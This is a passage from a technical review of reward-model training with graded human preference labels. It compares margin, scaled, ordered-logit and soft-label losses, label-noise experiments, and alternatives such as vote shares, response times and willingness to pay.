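The loss is the negative log probability of the annotator's label. For a single "better" label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.75, halfway between the boundaries. If the model scores the answers 4 points apart, this label pushes the scores closer together, as a soft label can. A single "much better" label still has no finite optimum, because no boundary lies above it.

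Learning the thresholds brings back the problem of scale. If the model has placed every training pair between the right thresholds, doubling all the scores and thresholds keeps every pair in place and makes every label more probable. For a pair midway between the thresholds for "better", doubling lowers the loss from 1.03 to 0.45, and quadrupling the original values lowers it to 0.10. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite optimum exists in this case. When they trained without a penalty, the thresholds and scores kept growing, and a penalty on the squared thresholds stopped the growth.

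The strength of the penalty then helps set the scale of the scores, so a gap of 2 under one penalty may not mean the same as a gap of 2 under another. If the data contain contradictory labels that the network can't memorise, the disagreement itself limits how far the scale can grow. The proof doesn't cover that case because it assumes the model can fit every label.

Thresholds deal well with compression that all annotators share. In the earlier example, true differences of 1, 2 and 4 became reports of 1, 1.5 and 2. If the label changes from "slightly better" to "better" at a report of 1.25 and to "much better" at 1.75, the boundaries on the true scale are at 1.41 and 2.83. An ordered logit model can learn those positions, up to the choice of unit, without anyone knowing the compression rule. This works if the noise enters when annotators perceive the difference and the compression comes afterwards,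 when they choose a label.

Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two answers mirrors the labels. If it doesn't, separate thresholds for each side can account for a constant tendency to favour the answer read last. They can't account for a shared taste for length or fluency, because that depends on the answer rather than its position. If fluent writing adds 0.5 to every annotator's impression of an answer, it adds 0.5 to the answer's score. Xing notes that a model with this kind of bias can fit the data perfectly.

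Shared thresholds also cannot account for annotators who use the scale differently. Suppose one annotator chooses "much better" above a perceived gap of 1.5 and another only above 3.5. At a true gap of 2.5, the first uses the label 73% of the time and the second 27%. If both label random samples of pairs, a model with shared thresholds treats the difference between them as extra noise. Around that gap, their combined labels are about a fifth less sensitive to a change in quality than either person's labels. If one annotator labels mostly code and the other mostly general questions, the model instead learns gaps that are too wide for code and too narrow for general questions. The same happens when two companies train their annotators differently, or when the meaning of "much" shifts from one batch to the next.

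Random errors also shrink the fitted margin. If annotators assign a fifth of the labels at random, a true gap of 2 produces a preference for A in 80% of cases instead of 88%. A model fitted only to the direction of those labels would learn a gap of 1.42, the same as if 10% of the labels were flipped. Moving the thresholds between grades can't correct this, because the errors include strong preferences for B, which no choice of thresholds can explain.

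A developer could fit separate thresholds for each annotator. This requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person to estimate several thresholds. The annotators' pairs also need to overlap, or at least be assigned at random. Otherwise, a person who often chooses "much better" may be applying that label generously or may have received pairs with wide gaps in quality, and the labels fit both explanations equally well.

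## Training experiments with graded labels and with added noise

Training experiments can show how closely real networks follow the calculations in the previous section. Researchers have trained reward models with and without degree labels, and have deliberately corrupted labels. Most of these experiments measure accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. A model that scores the better answer 0.1 higher is as accurate as one that scores it 10 higher, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the gaps match what people mean by "slightly" or "much" better.

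### Meta adds a margin and drops it again

Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. On Meta's own safety test set, the safety model agreed with the annotator on 94.3% of the pairs labelled "significantly better" but on only 55.3% of those labelled "negligibly better / unsure". If annotators had picked the degrees of preference at random, the model's accuracy would have been about the same for every label. The degrees therefore carry information about the answers or about how sure the annotators were.

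These accuracies also provide a rough check on Meta's margins. If a reward model always agreed with the majority of annotators, its accuracy would equal the size of that majority. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the safety model's accuracies of 94.3% and 55.3% would then imply reward gaps of 2.81 and 0.21, close to the 3 and 0 in Meta's larger set of margins. But the helpfulness model was right on only about 80% of its "significantly better" pairs, which implies a gap of about 1.4. Some of the difference may come from the model's mistakes, which make the implied gaps too small. Even so, the same label may well need different margins for safety and helpfulness.

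Touvron and colleagues also trained the helpfulness model without margins and with each of their two sets of margins. Either set raised average accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The gain was about 1.5 points on "significantly better" pairs, while the large margins slightly lowered accuracy on pairs with the weakest label. Both sets also pushed the scores towards two extremes, the large margins more strongly. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of scores, which accuracy doesn't measure.

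Meta removed the margin from the loss for Llama 3 because, according to its 2024 paper on the model, the improvements diminished as the data grew. This fits the calculations in the previous section, since a network that sees many similar pairs can learn their gaps from how often annotators choose each response.

Meta still used the degrees to select data for Llama 3. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the developers treated "significantly better" and "better" as one label and discarded the weaker degrees. This requires less of annotators than using a margin does, because they only have to separate clear preferences from doubtful ones, and nobody has to decide how far apart the degrees are.

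### Three losses on the same pairs

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 training pairs. They tried each loss from two starting points: a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and the same model after training it to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They then tested each reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that each have a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The overall score is the mean of four category scores.

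| Starting point and loss | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings model, plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Ratings model, margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
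| Ratings model, scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss scored highest from both starting points. From the first, the margin loss tied with the plain loss overall, but it scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. From the second, it scored 0.3 points higher than the plain loss overall.

The ratings model already scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. Training it further with the plain loss lowered its score by 0.3 points, while the margin loss left it unchanged and the scaled loss raised it by 0.7. The lower half of the table doesn't compare training with and without degrees of preference, because the model had already learned something from the ratings about how far apart answers are in quality.

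These differences are small for a benchmark of this size. A score of 92% on 2,985 tasks has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of tasks alone. Retraining with another random seed would add variation, and the table gives one score per loss without error bars. In the upper half, the plain loss also used a learning rate 50% higher than the other two. The scaled loss scored highest twice, which is somewhat reassuring, but both results come from the same pairs and the same test.

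If the advantage is real, it may come from giving more weight to reliable votes and have little to do with distance. The scaled loss gives strong labels more influence, and a strong label is more likely to have the right direction. The data selection for Llama 3 favored reliable votes in a similar way.

Nvidia's filter had removed the most disputed pairs, so the experiment also can't show how the margin loss behaves on them. The calculations predict the most inflated gaps for these pairs.

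### Degrees from a simulated crowd

Liu and colleagues interpret a degree label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer an answer. On a five-level scale, "better" stands for 1, "slightly better" for 0.75 and a tie for 0.5. They use these values in the soft-label loss. Their main assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd, is that the labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, the labels for that pair would average 0.8 on any scale.

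Under this assumption, they prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem, a measure of how easily a model can fit noise. In their experiments, finer labels led to higher accuracy on both held-out pairs and RewardBench. In another experiment, including a certain proportion of ties worked better than training on the same number of pairs without ties. They repeated the runs and report confidence intervals.

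No person supplied the degrees, however. Liu and colleagues took a dataset with only binary choices, scored the answers with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and turned each score gap into a preference share. They then drew labels at random from that share and used them to train models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. If the share is 0.8, their sampling rule gives these labels:

| Scale | Possible labels | Chance of each | Variance |
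|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 1 or 0 | 80%, 20% | 0.16 |
| Three levels | 1 or 0.5 | 60%, 40% | 0.06 |
| Five levels | 1 or 0.75 | 20%, 80% | 0.01 |

With a two-level scale, the simulated annotator picks the wrong answer a fifth of the time. With three or five levels, it never does, because the rule uses only the two labels nearest to the true share. The finer scale therefore adds information about degree and also removes every error in direction. Real annotators who misread an answer would still misread it on a finer scale. The experiment shows how useful graded labels would be if people could give them almost perfectly, but it is uncertain whether they can.

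Response compression would also break the assumption. If 90% of people prefer A but annotators cautiously tick "slightly better", the soft label is 0.75 and the best gap is 1.10 instead of 2.20. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This would supply the missing conversion from judged degree to choice frequency, the unit that the loss uses. But annotators would then have to estimate other people's opinions, and these experiments don't test whether they can.

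### Ordered logit reward models

Afsharrad and colleagues used preference strengths graded by people, from two Nvidia datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. On each dataset, they trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Zephyr families. They tested the ordered logit model with symmetric thresholds, a version with separate thresholds for each direction, and an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a penalty for every threshold that the reward gap falls on the wrong side of. They compared these with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses.

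Each method produced six models, one for each combination of three base models and two datasets. Testing them on two benchmarks gives 12 comparisons. The table shows each method's average accuracy over its six models and the number of comparisons in which it had the highest overall score. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and avoid favoring a response for its attractive style.

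| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Scaled loss | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Target margins | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |
| Ordered logit, separate thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit model was best on average, but the results varied a good deal with the base model. Its largest lead over the best of the three losses with hand-picked numbers was 4.1 points, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced Llama with Zephyr, the ordered logit model finished 3.9 points behind soft labels. With Mistral, the scaled loss beat it on RewardBench for both datasets.

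The ranking that Wang and colleagues found did not replicate consistently either. With HelpSteer2 and RewardBench, the scaled loss scored higher than the margin loss for Mistral and Zephyr, but 4.5 points lower for Llama, the family they had used.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained every model with a single random seed and report no error bars, but their results give some idea of how much runs vary. The two ordered logit models differ only in that one has three threshold parameters and the other six, out of billions in the network. The version with six can reproduce anything the other can, yet it scored 3 to 4 points lower on average. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as support for symmetric preferences. Three extra parameters seem unlikely to cause so much overfitting, so some of the difference probably comes from chance or the choice of checkpoint.

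The tuning may also have favoured their method. They tuned the penalty on the thresholds for each model and dataset but describe no similar search over the target margins. For the methods with thresholds, they also excluded checkpoints from periods when the thresholds were changing rapidly. This is reasonable for an unstable method, but it gave them more freedom in choosing checkpoints.

A larger gap is that the main comparison omits the plain loss. All six methods use the degrees, so the table can't show whether using them helps. Afsharrad and colleagues report the plain loss only in an analysis of mistakes by Llama models trained on HelpSteer2. The plain model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the ordered logit model made 282. In these errors, the plain model scored the wrongly preferred answer 3.83 points higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordered logit model.

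The drop in the number of errors is the more useful result, though the count doesn't match the main table. With 282 errors in 2,985 tasks, accuracy would be 90.6%, but the same method scores 84.3% in the table. The unequal sizes of the benchmark's categories don't seem to explain the difference, so the two figures may come from different checkpoints.

The 87% reduction in average error size that Afsharrad and colleagues report is much weaker evidence. The penalty on the thresholds keeps all of the ordered logit model's scores small, whereas nothing in the plain loss limits them. Shrinking every score gap to an eighth of its size would by itself reduce the average error by about 87%. To show that the ordered logit model is less confident when it is wrong, researchers would have to divide its average gap on the pairs it misranks by its average gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

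### Predicting the degree

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can predict the degree label itself, which is unusual. Their test set has 448 pairs from HelpSteer2, labeled from −3 to 3 with zero for a tie, so a correct prediction must match both direction and degree. They compared the ordered logit model with models trained with the other losses, and fitted thresholds for those models after training.

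The first row of the table is an estimate, not a result from their paper. It shows the expected result of calling every pair a tie, based on the label distribution that Wang and colleagues published.

| Method | Exactly right | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a tie | 22% | 55% | 83% | 1.40 |
| Scaled loss, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
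| Margin loss, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Ordered logit | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |

The ordered logit model was within one level of the label 72.5% of the time, compared with 55% for a constant guess, so it clearly learned something about the labels, but less than the 72.5% alone suggests. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, it was exactly right about 55% of the time and within one level about 85% of the time, according to the text of the paper. On the HelpSteer2 training pairs, it was exactly right 60.2% of the time, about twice as often as on the test pairs, so it had partly memorised the labels of individual pairs.

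The models with thresholds added later did worse than the constant guess on every measure. Two of them did worse than labels drawn at random, which would be off by about 2.1 levels on average. Reward models that usually get the direction right shouldn't do so badly, so something probably went wrong in the fitting, possibly because Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds to score gaps on the training pairs. A network can make those gaps much larger than the gaps on new pairs. They conclude that thresholds must be learned together with the scores. A fairer test would fit the later thresholds on pairs that the network had not trained on.

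None of these figures measures degree separately from direction. A model that predicted every direction correctly and always chose the middle degree would be within one level on every pair except the ties. To test whether fitted gaps follow human degrees, researchers would have to report how often the degree is right when the direction is right, and compare that with chance.

### Shifted labels and random labels

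Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels in two ways and retrained the ordered logit model with Llama. In one version, they moved a label one level up or down with equal probability. In the other, they replaced the label with one of the seven chosen at random. The last column of the table gives the expected share of preferences that the random labels reverse.

| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random | Reversed by random labels |
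|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 | 65.5 | 59.7 | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 | 64.7 | 45.2 | 43% |

Accuracy hardly changed even when every label was shifted by one level. Such a shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse a preference. Random labels do reverse preferences, and accuracy falls as the reversals increase. Errors in direction therefore reduced accuracy far more than one-level errors in degree.

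The result for shifted labels also shows how little these benchmarks measure the degree of preference. With Nvidia's mix of labels, shifting every label changes about nine in ten of them, yet the RewardBench score was slightly higher than with clean data. Worse labels can hardly explain the rise from 80.8 to 84.6 as the corruption increased from 75% to 100%, which suggests that two runs can differ by almost 4 points for reasons unrelated to label quality. Most of the differences between losses are no larger than that.

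Afsharrad and colleagues also checked the predicted degrees against clean validation labels and found them about equally accurate at every level of shift noise. This result is better evidence about the margins than the benchmark scores, and it agrees with the earlier calculation that random errors in degree do little harm when a network pools many similar pairs. On the training set, predictions became less accurate as the noise increased, so the network was not simply memorising the shifted labels.

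They call this "systematic shift noise" and say the learned thresholds absorb it. But half of the shifts go up and half go down, so there is no consistent shift to absorb, except in the labels at the ends of the scale. The experiment doesn't test what happens when annotators choose a label one degree too high every time, whether all annotators do this or only some.

### Wrong directions, with no degrees

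Noise also matters for losses that ignore the degree of preference. Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers, using binary labels with error rates from about 5% to 38%. A classifier takes one answer at a time and learns to predict whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the answer's score. The study covers six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling answers, six noise levels, three kinds of reward model, four amounts of data and five random seeds, for a total of more than 12,000 runs.

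Sun and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are an effective and more flexible alternative. Their design guards against lucky runs much better than single-seed designs do. However, they judge a reward model by whether it ranks answers correctly, so its success under noise does not show whether the gaps between its scores are accurate. Classifiers and Bradley-Terry models can produce very different gaps. Suppose answers A and B are compared only with each other and A wins 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is 1.39. A classifier gives A log-odds of 1.39 and B log-odds of −1.39, so its gap is 2.77. Both methods rank A first, but the classifier's scores would push a language model trained on them twice as strongly towards A.

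The largest recent experiment with noisy labels is a scaling study from September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much a language model can gain from M comparisons. They derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward, K limits how far training may move the model from its starting point, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More comparisons help very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The same upper limit holds with noiseless labels and with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

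To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards and trained much smaller reward models on labels generated from them. The noiseless labels always favoured the answer with the higher true reward. The noisy labels were drawn at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. They then used the small models to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

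The gain still followed the predicted curve. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variance between training sets when the labels were noiseless and 95.1% when they were noisy. These percentages reflect how well the formula fits the shape of the curve, not its height, so they don't show that the noise did little harm. Aouad and colleagues drew the noisy labels once and kept the same starting weights. This isolates the effect of the noise but doesn't show how much the results would vary with another draw.

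The effect of label noise depends as much on where the errors fall as on how many there are. Bradley-Terry sampling makes 33.6% of the labels wrong, but most of the errors fall on pairs whose true rewards are close, where picking the wrong answer loses little reward. If the same share of labels flipped regardless of the gap, no fitted gap could exceed 0.68. The plain loss also matches the Bradley-Terry noise exactly, so with enough data it can recover the true gaps. Noiseless labels are less informative in one respect, because they record which answer is better but not how often a person would choose it.

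One test in the study did depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Instead of always taking the highest-scoring answer, Aouad and colleagues weighted each answer by the exponential of its score, which imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the formula fitted the smallest model about as well as before, at 94.7%. But they tried many strengths of weighting, which compensates for scores that are too large or too small overall. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether training recovered the right gaps, and none about human degrees of preference.

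### Simulated noise and human noise

All these corruption experiments make errors independently from one label to the next, but human errors are often correlated because annotators differ in how they use the scale and share some tastes. Pooling similar pairs doesn't average out an error that affects all of them, so the robustness that Afsharrad and colleagues found is probably close to a best case.

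A more realistic experiment would corrupt labels by annotator. For example, a researcher could raise every degree of preference from half of the annotators by one level, and give those annotators mostly code while the others label general questions. If the fitted gaps for code then widened, the reward model would have learned those annotators' inflated labels as larger differences between the code answers.

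A simpler control would show whether the scaled loss benefits from the degrees. Researchers could keep the direction of every label in Nvidia's data, shuffle the degrees randomly among the pairs, and train again with several seeds. If the 1.2-point advantage over the plain loss survived the shuffling, it could not have come from the degrees the annotators gave. The same control would also work for the margin loss, and there it would show how much of the spread in the scores comes only from the numbers the designer chose.

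## Estimating preference strength without asking for a degree

Developers can estimate the strength of a preference from evidence such as how many people share it or how quickly each person chose. This avoids having to interpret what annotators mean by "slightly" or "much", but most of these substitutes measure something other than how strongly a person feels.

### Consensus and intensity

Suppose ten people compare two answers. Nine would pay $1 to get A instead of B, and the tenth would pay $20 to get B. The consensus is 90% for A, but the average intensity is (9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −$1.10, which favours B.

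More choices from the same kinds of people won't make the two measures agree. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when tastes differ, a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by the Borda rule, even with unlimited data. Roughly, this rule orders answers by the share of comparisons they win, which can differ from the order of their average utility.

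A developer who wants to predict the next user's choice needs to know what share of people prefer each response. Maximizing total benefit requires knowing how strong those preferences are, and assuming that one person's dollar or degree of preference is comparable with another's.

### Vote shares

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, turn a vote into a target margin. If n judges choose between A and B, the margin is

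m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

A 9 to 1 vote gives a margin of 0.8 and an even split gives 0. The margin loss uses this value together with the original annotator's choice. The researchers thought it too expensive to have people relabel existing datasets, so they sampled ten judgements of each pair from one language model, Llama-3 70B. These samples measure that model's confidence, which may be only weakly related to how ten people would split.

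To test the method, three annotators looked at 150 pairs and guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. Adding the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the average guess from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts have several correct answers, and left it at 0.80 on the other 44. On the 50 pairs from datasets outside the training data, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49, but a correlation from so few pairs has a standard error of more than 0.1. The comparison also relies on three people's guesses about what others prefer, and those guesses could all be wrong in the same way.

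The formula has two weaknesses that would remain even with real voters. The margin doesn't depend on which side won, so if the original annotator chose A and nine of the ten judges chose B, the pair still gets a margin of 0.8 in favour of A. An even split gives a margin of zero, which leaves the plain loss, so training still pushes the two scores apart. Using the vote share as a soft label avoids both problems, because the loss is then lowest at a score gap of 0 for an even split and 2.20 in favour of the majority for a 9 to 1 vote.

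A vote among a few people is also a coarse measure. Three voters can only split 3 to 0 or 2 to 1, so they give only two levels of strength. A unanimous vote can also come from a narrow gap as well as a wide one, as an earlier calculation showed.

There is better evidence for votes from real people. *ResponseRank* trains a reward model on rankings of preferences by strength. For two preferences, of which the first is the stronger, the model's score gaps d₁ and d₂ give the observed ranking this probability:

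e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1) × e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)

The second factor is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. With a gap of 2 for the stronger preference and 1 for the weaker, the ranking has a probability of 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.22. Training therefore favours a wider gap for the stronger preference, without anyone having to choose a number for either.

The researchers tried several measures of strength on MultiPref, the dataset with four labels per pair, and averaged 30 training runs for each. Ranking pairs by how much the four annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench, by 3.0 points over the plain loss. Ranking them by the annotators' own "slight" or "clear" ratings raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers also tried random rankings as a control, much like the shuffling proposed at the end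 of the previous section. These improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs, so the form of the loss explains some of the gain there, but they did not help on RewardBench 2.

This is the most direct comparison of consensus with stated degree on human data, and consensus did better. But the comparison was uneven, because each agreement figure came from four people and each stated degree from one. The stated degrees also had only two levels, so many pairs were tied and couldn't be ranked against each other.

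### Response time

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for A or B builds up at random until it reaches a boundary. If u is the difference in utility, and a is the distance to either boundary, then

probability of choosing A = σ(2au)

average decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au)

The first line is the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 2au. In the next table, a is 1 and the unit of time is the average time for an indifferent person.

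| Difference in utility | Bradley-Terry gap | Share of choices for A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The choices hardly change between the last two rows, but the decision time falls by almost a third. Response time is therefore most useful for strong preferences, which is also where degree labels are most useful in Bürkner's calculation.

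Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, code a choice as 1 or −1 and divide the average choice by the average decision time, which gives u / a. They used this estimate in a system that asks a person a series of questions to find the best of several options. In simulations, the system picked the wrong option less often when it used decision times as well as choices. The simulated choices and times came from drift-diffusion models fitted to each participant in three existing datasets, so they followed the theory by construction.

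Echenique and colleagues use response times to recover a group's average preference intensity when each person chooses only once. They weight each choice by its speed. With a boundary of 1, a choice gets a weight of 3.0 if it takes a quarter of an indifferent person's average time, 1.0 if it takes half that time, and 0.16 if it takes the full time. If nine people choose A in the full time and one chooses B in a quarter of it, the average is (9 × 0.16 − 3.0) / 10 = −0.16, which favours B. The method can therefore detect a minority's strong preference that vote shares would miss.

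It can also mistake a careless click for a strong preference. An annotator who picks B without reading either answer will be quick, and in this example that click would outweigh nine considered choices. The researchers estimate the boundary from the same response times, mainly the fastest ones, so careless clicks would distort that estimate as well. They tested the method on simulations and on a laboratory dataset of choices between money sooner and money later, which take little reading.

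Differences between people also cause error. When two people are both indifferent, the one with a boundary of 2 takes four times as long to decide as the one with a boundary of 1. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also fixes the boundary and assumes that several annotators share exactly the same reward parameters, which seems optimistic given how much annotators disagree.

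Reading time is probably the worst problem with using response times to compare language model answers. Two answers of 400 words each take more than three minutes to read at 250 words a minute, while the decision may take seconds. Li and colleagues treat the time before deliberation starts as a constant for each person, which is reasonable for pictures of snacks but not for answers of different lengths. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a loss that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward. This protects against imprecise estimates, but probably not against response times that are mostly reading time.

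Response time did poorly in the MultiPref experiment. *ResponseRank* compared times only within the same annotator and grouped pairs by length, which should have removed much of the error from differences in personal speed and reading time. But the annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, and the recorded times may include that work. A fairer test would stop timing when the annotator chooses and collect the ratings and justifications afterwards.

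### An ensemble of reward models

A developer can also estimate preference strength without collecting new data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues, based mainly at Fudan University, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's early preference data, each with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference over the ten models.

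The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models' scores conflicted with labels they had been trained on. On separate validation pairs, the Fudan group compared the original labels with GPT-4's judgements. The two matched for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. Reversing the labels on the fifth of the training pairs with the lowest averages improved a model trained on them.

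The ensemble is therefore good at finding suspicious labels, but this is evidence that it can identify which answer is better, not how much better it is. A pair can have a high average because the better answer is far better, or because it has an obvious feature that annotators nearly always favour. One of the highest averages, 9.16, was for a pair with a refusal to give a singer's home address. A model could learn to score such refusals highly without learning how much better they are.

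The Fudan group also used the averages as target margins. (Their printed formula subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, but that is presumably a misprint.) A calculation for a single pair suggests that these margins add no information. Suppose 75% of labels favour A, so the ensemble has learned a gap of 1.10. In the second round of training, a label for A gets a margin of 1.10, and a label for B gets −1.10 because it goes against the ensemble. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.20, twice the first one, and the same doubling occurs whatever share of labels favours A. If the new model can fit everything the ensemble fitted, the developer could get the same result by doubling the ensemble's scores.

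Real training stops early and networks memorise some labels, so margins from an ensemble could still help by averaging out random variation between runs. The Fudan group report better performance with these margins, although on the 10% of the data with the strongest preferences, the margin alone brought only a minor gain. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) also derives margins from the reward model's confidence, as a cheaper substitute for human annotation.

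Neither method can correct a systematic error in the labels. If annotators favour long answers, all ten models learn to score long answers higher, and the ensemble estimates a strong preference with little spread. Only the training order varied between models, so the spread shows how much the result depends on that order. Training each model on labels from different annotators would be more informative.

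### Willingness to pay

To measure how much a preference matters as well as how consistent it is, Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. A count of choices can make correcting a spelling mistake look as important as correcting dangerous medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum prove that choices alone can't always identify the model a developer would prefer. Two developers may agree on the better answer to every prompt and still want different models, because one cares more about the medical prompts.

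The amount w goes directly into the loss:

loss = (Δ − w)²

This is lowest when the gap equals w, or the mean of the amounts if a pair has several. For the ten people at the start of this section, the fitted gap would be −1.10. This method is the most direct attempt here to estimate average intensity.

Five labellers gave more than 25,000 amounts, and Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This removes the habit of naming large or small sums, but like separate thresholds for each annotator, it works only if everyone gets a similar mix of pairs. (The same correction would work for degree labels.)

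In one experiment, labellers compared two imaginary models that differed on three prompts. Adding up the amounts they had given for the three prompts picked the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method that used only their choices. The result is encouraging, but the same labellers supplied both the amounts and the overall verdicts, so they may have reached their verdicts by adding up the amounts they had just written down. Whitfill and Slocum also report that they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

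Their training experiment is weaker evidence. They trained one language model with DPO and another with the squared loss, then checked how often each favoured the answer people preferred on held-out pairs. The rates were 51.1% for DPO and 51.6% for the squared loss, barely above chance. Weighting the pairs by the amounts gave 52.8% and 56.7%. Changing the regularisation strength moved the unweighted rate for the squared loss from 65% down to 34%, so a four-point difference at one setting is weak evidence.

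Labellers didn't have to pay the amounts they stated, and hypothetical amounts may differ from real ones, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds the difference is usually modest. More importantly, they don't report how closely labellers' amounts matched or whether anyone would repeat an amount. They report only a "congruence" of about 67% on a small shared set, which presumably means how often labellers preferred the same answer. A money scale has more levels than a three-degree scale, and the questionnaire studies suggest that people may not use the extra levels consistently. Five labellers are also too few to show how amounts vary with income or familiarity with the task.

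### Asking which preference is stronger

The measurement theorists' solution was to have people order the gaps themselves. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, bring this into training. An annotator sees two pairs for which the better answer is already known and says which of the two preferences is stronger. The loss is

loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

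The target margin for the stronger preference is the model's current gap for the weaker one. Training treats this target as a fixed number, since the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The researchers also limit the target to between 0 and 10 to keep training stable.

These second-order comparisons came from language models, not people. In the first set of experiments, the researchers derived them from the scores in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rate answers. In the second, they asked GPT-4.1-mini to compare preferences drawn from 5,000 pairs. The table shows how strongly the trained model's gaps correlated with the differences in UltraFeedback scores, and how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those of a model trained with plain DPO.

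| Training | Correlation, comparisons from scores | Win rate | Correlation, comparisons from GPT-4.1-mini | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.29 | – | 0.12 | – |
| Score differences as target margins | 0.34 | 61.3% | 0.10 | 56.9% |
| Score differences as weights | 0.34 | 53.7% | 0.15 | 50.7% |
| Second-order comparisons | 0.36 | 62.4% | 0.14 | 62.2% |

In the first pair of columns, second-order comparisons surprisingly did slightly better than the score differences used to derive them, although they contain less information. Some of the benefit may come from weighting. A preference stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one in about 90% of random comparisons, so it gets a direct push nine times as often as a preference stronger than only 10%. Weighting can't be the whole explanation, because using score differences as weights gave a much lower win rate. Even at the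 best correlation, 0.36, the fitted gaps share only 13% of their variance with the scores.

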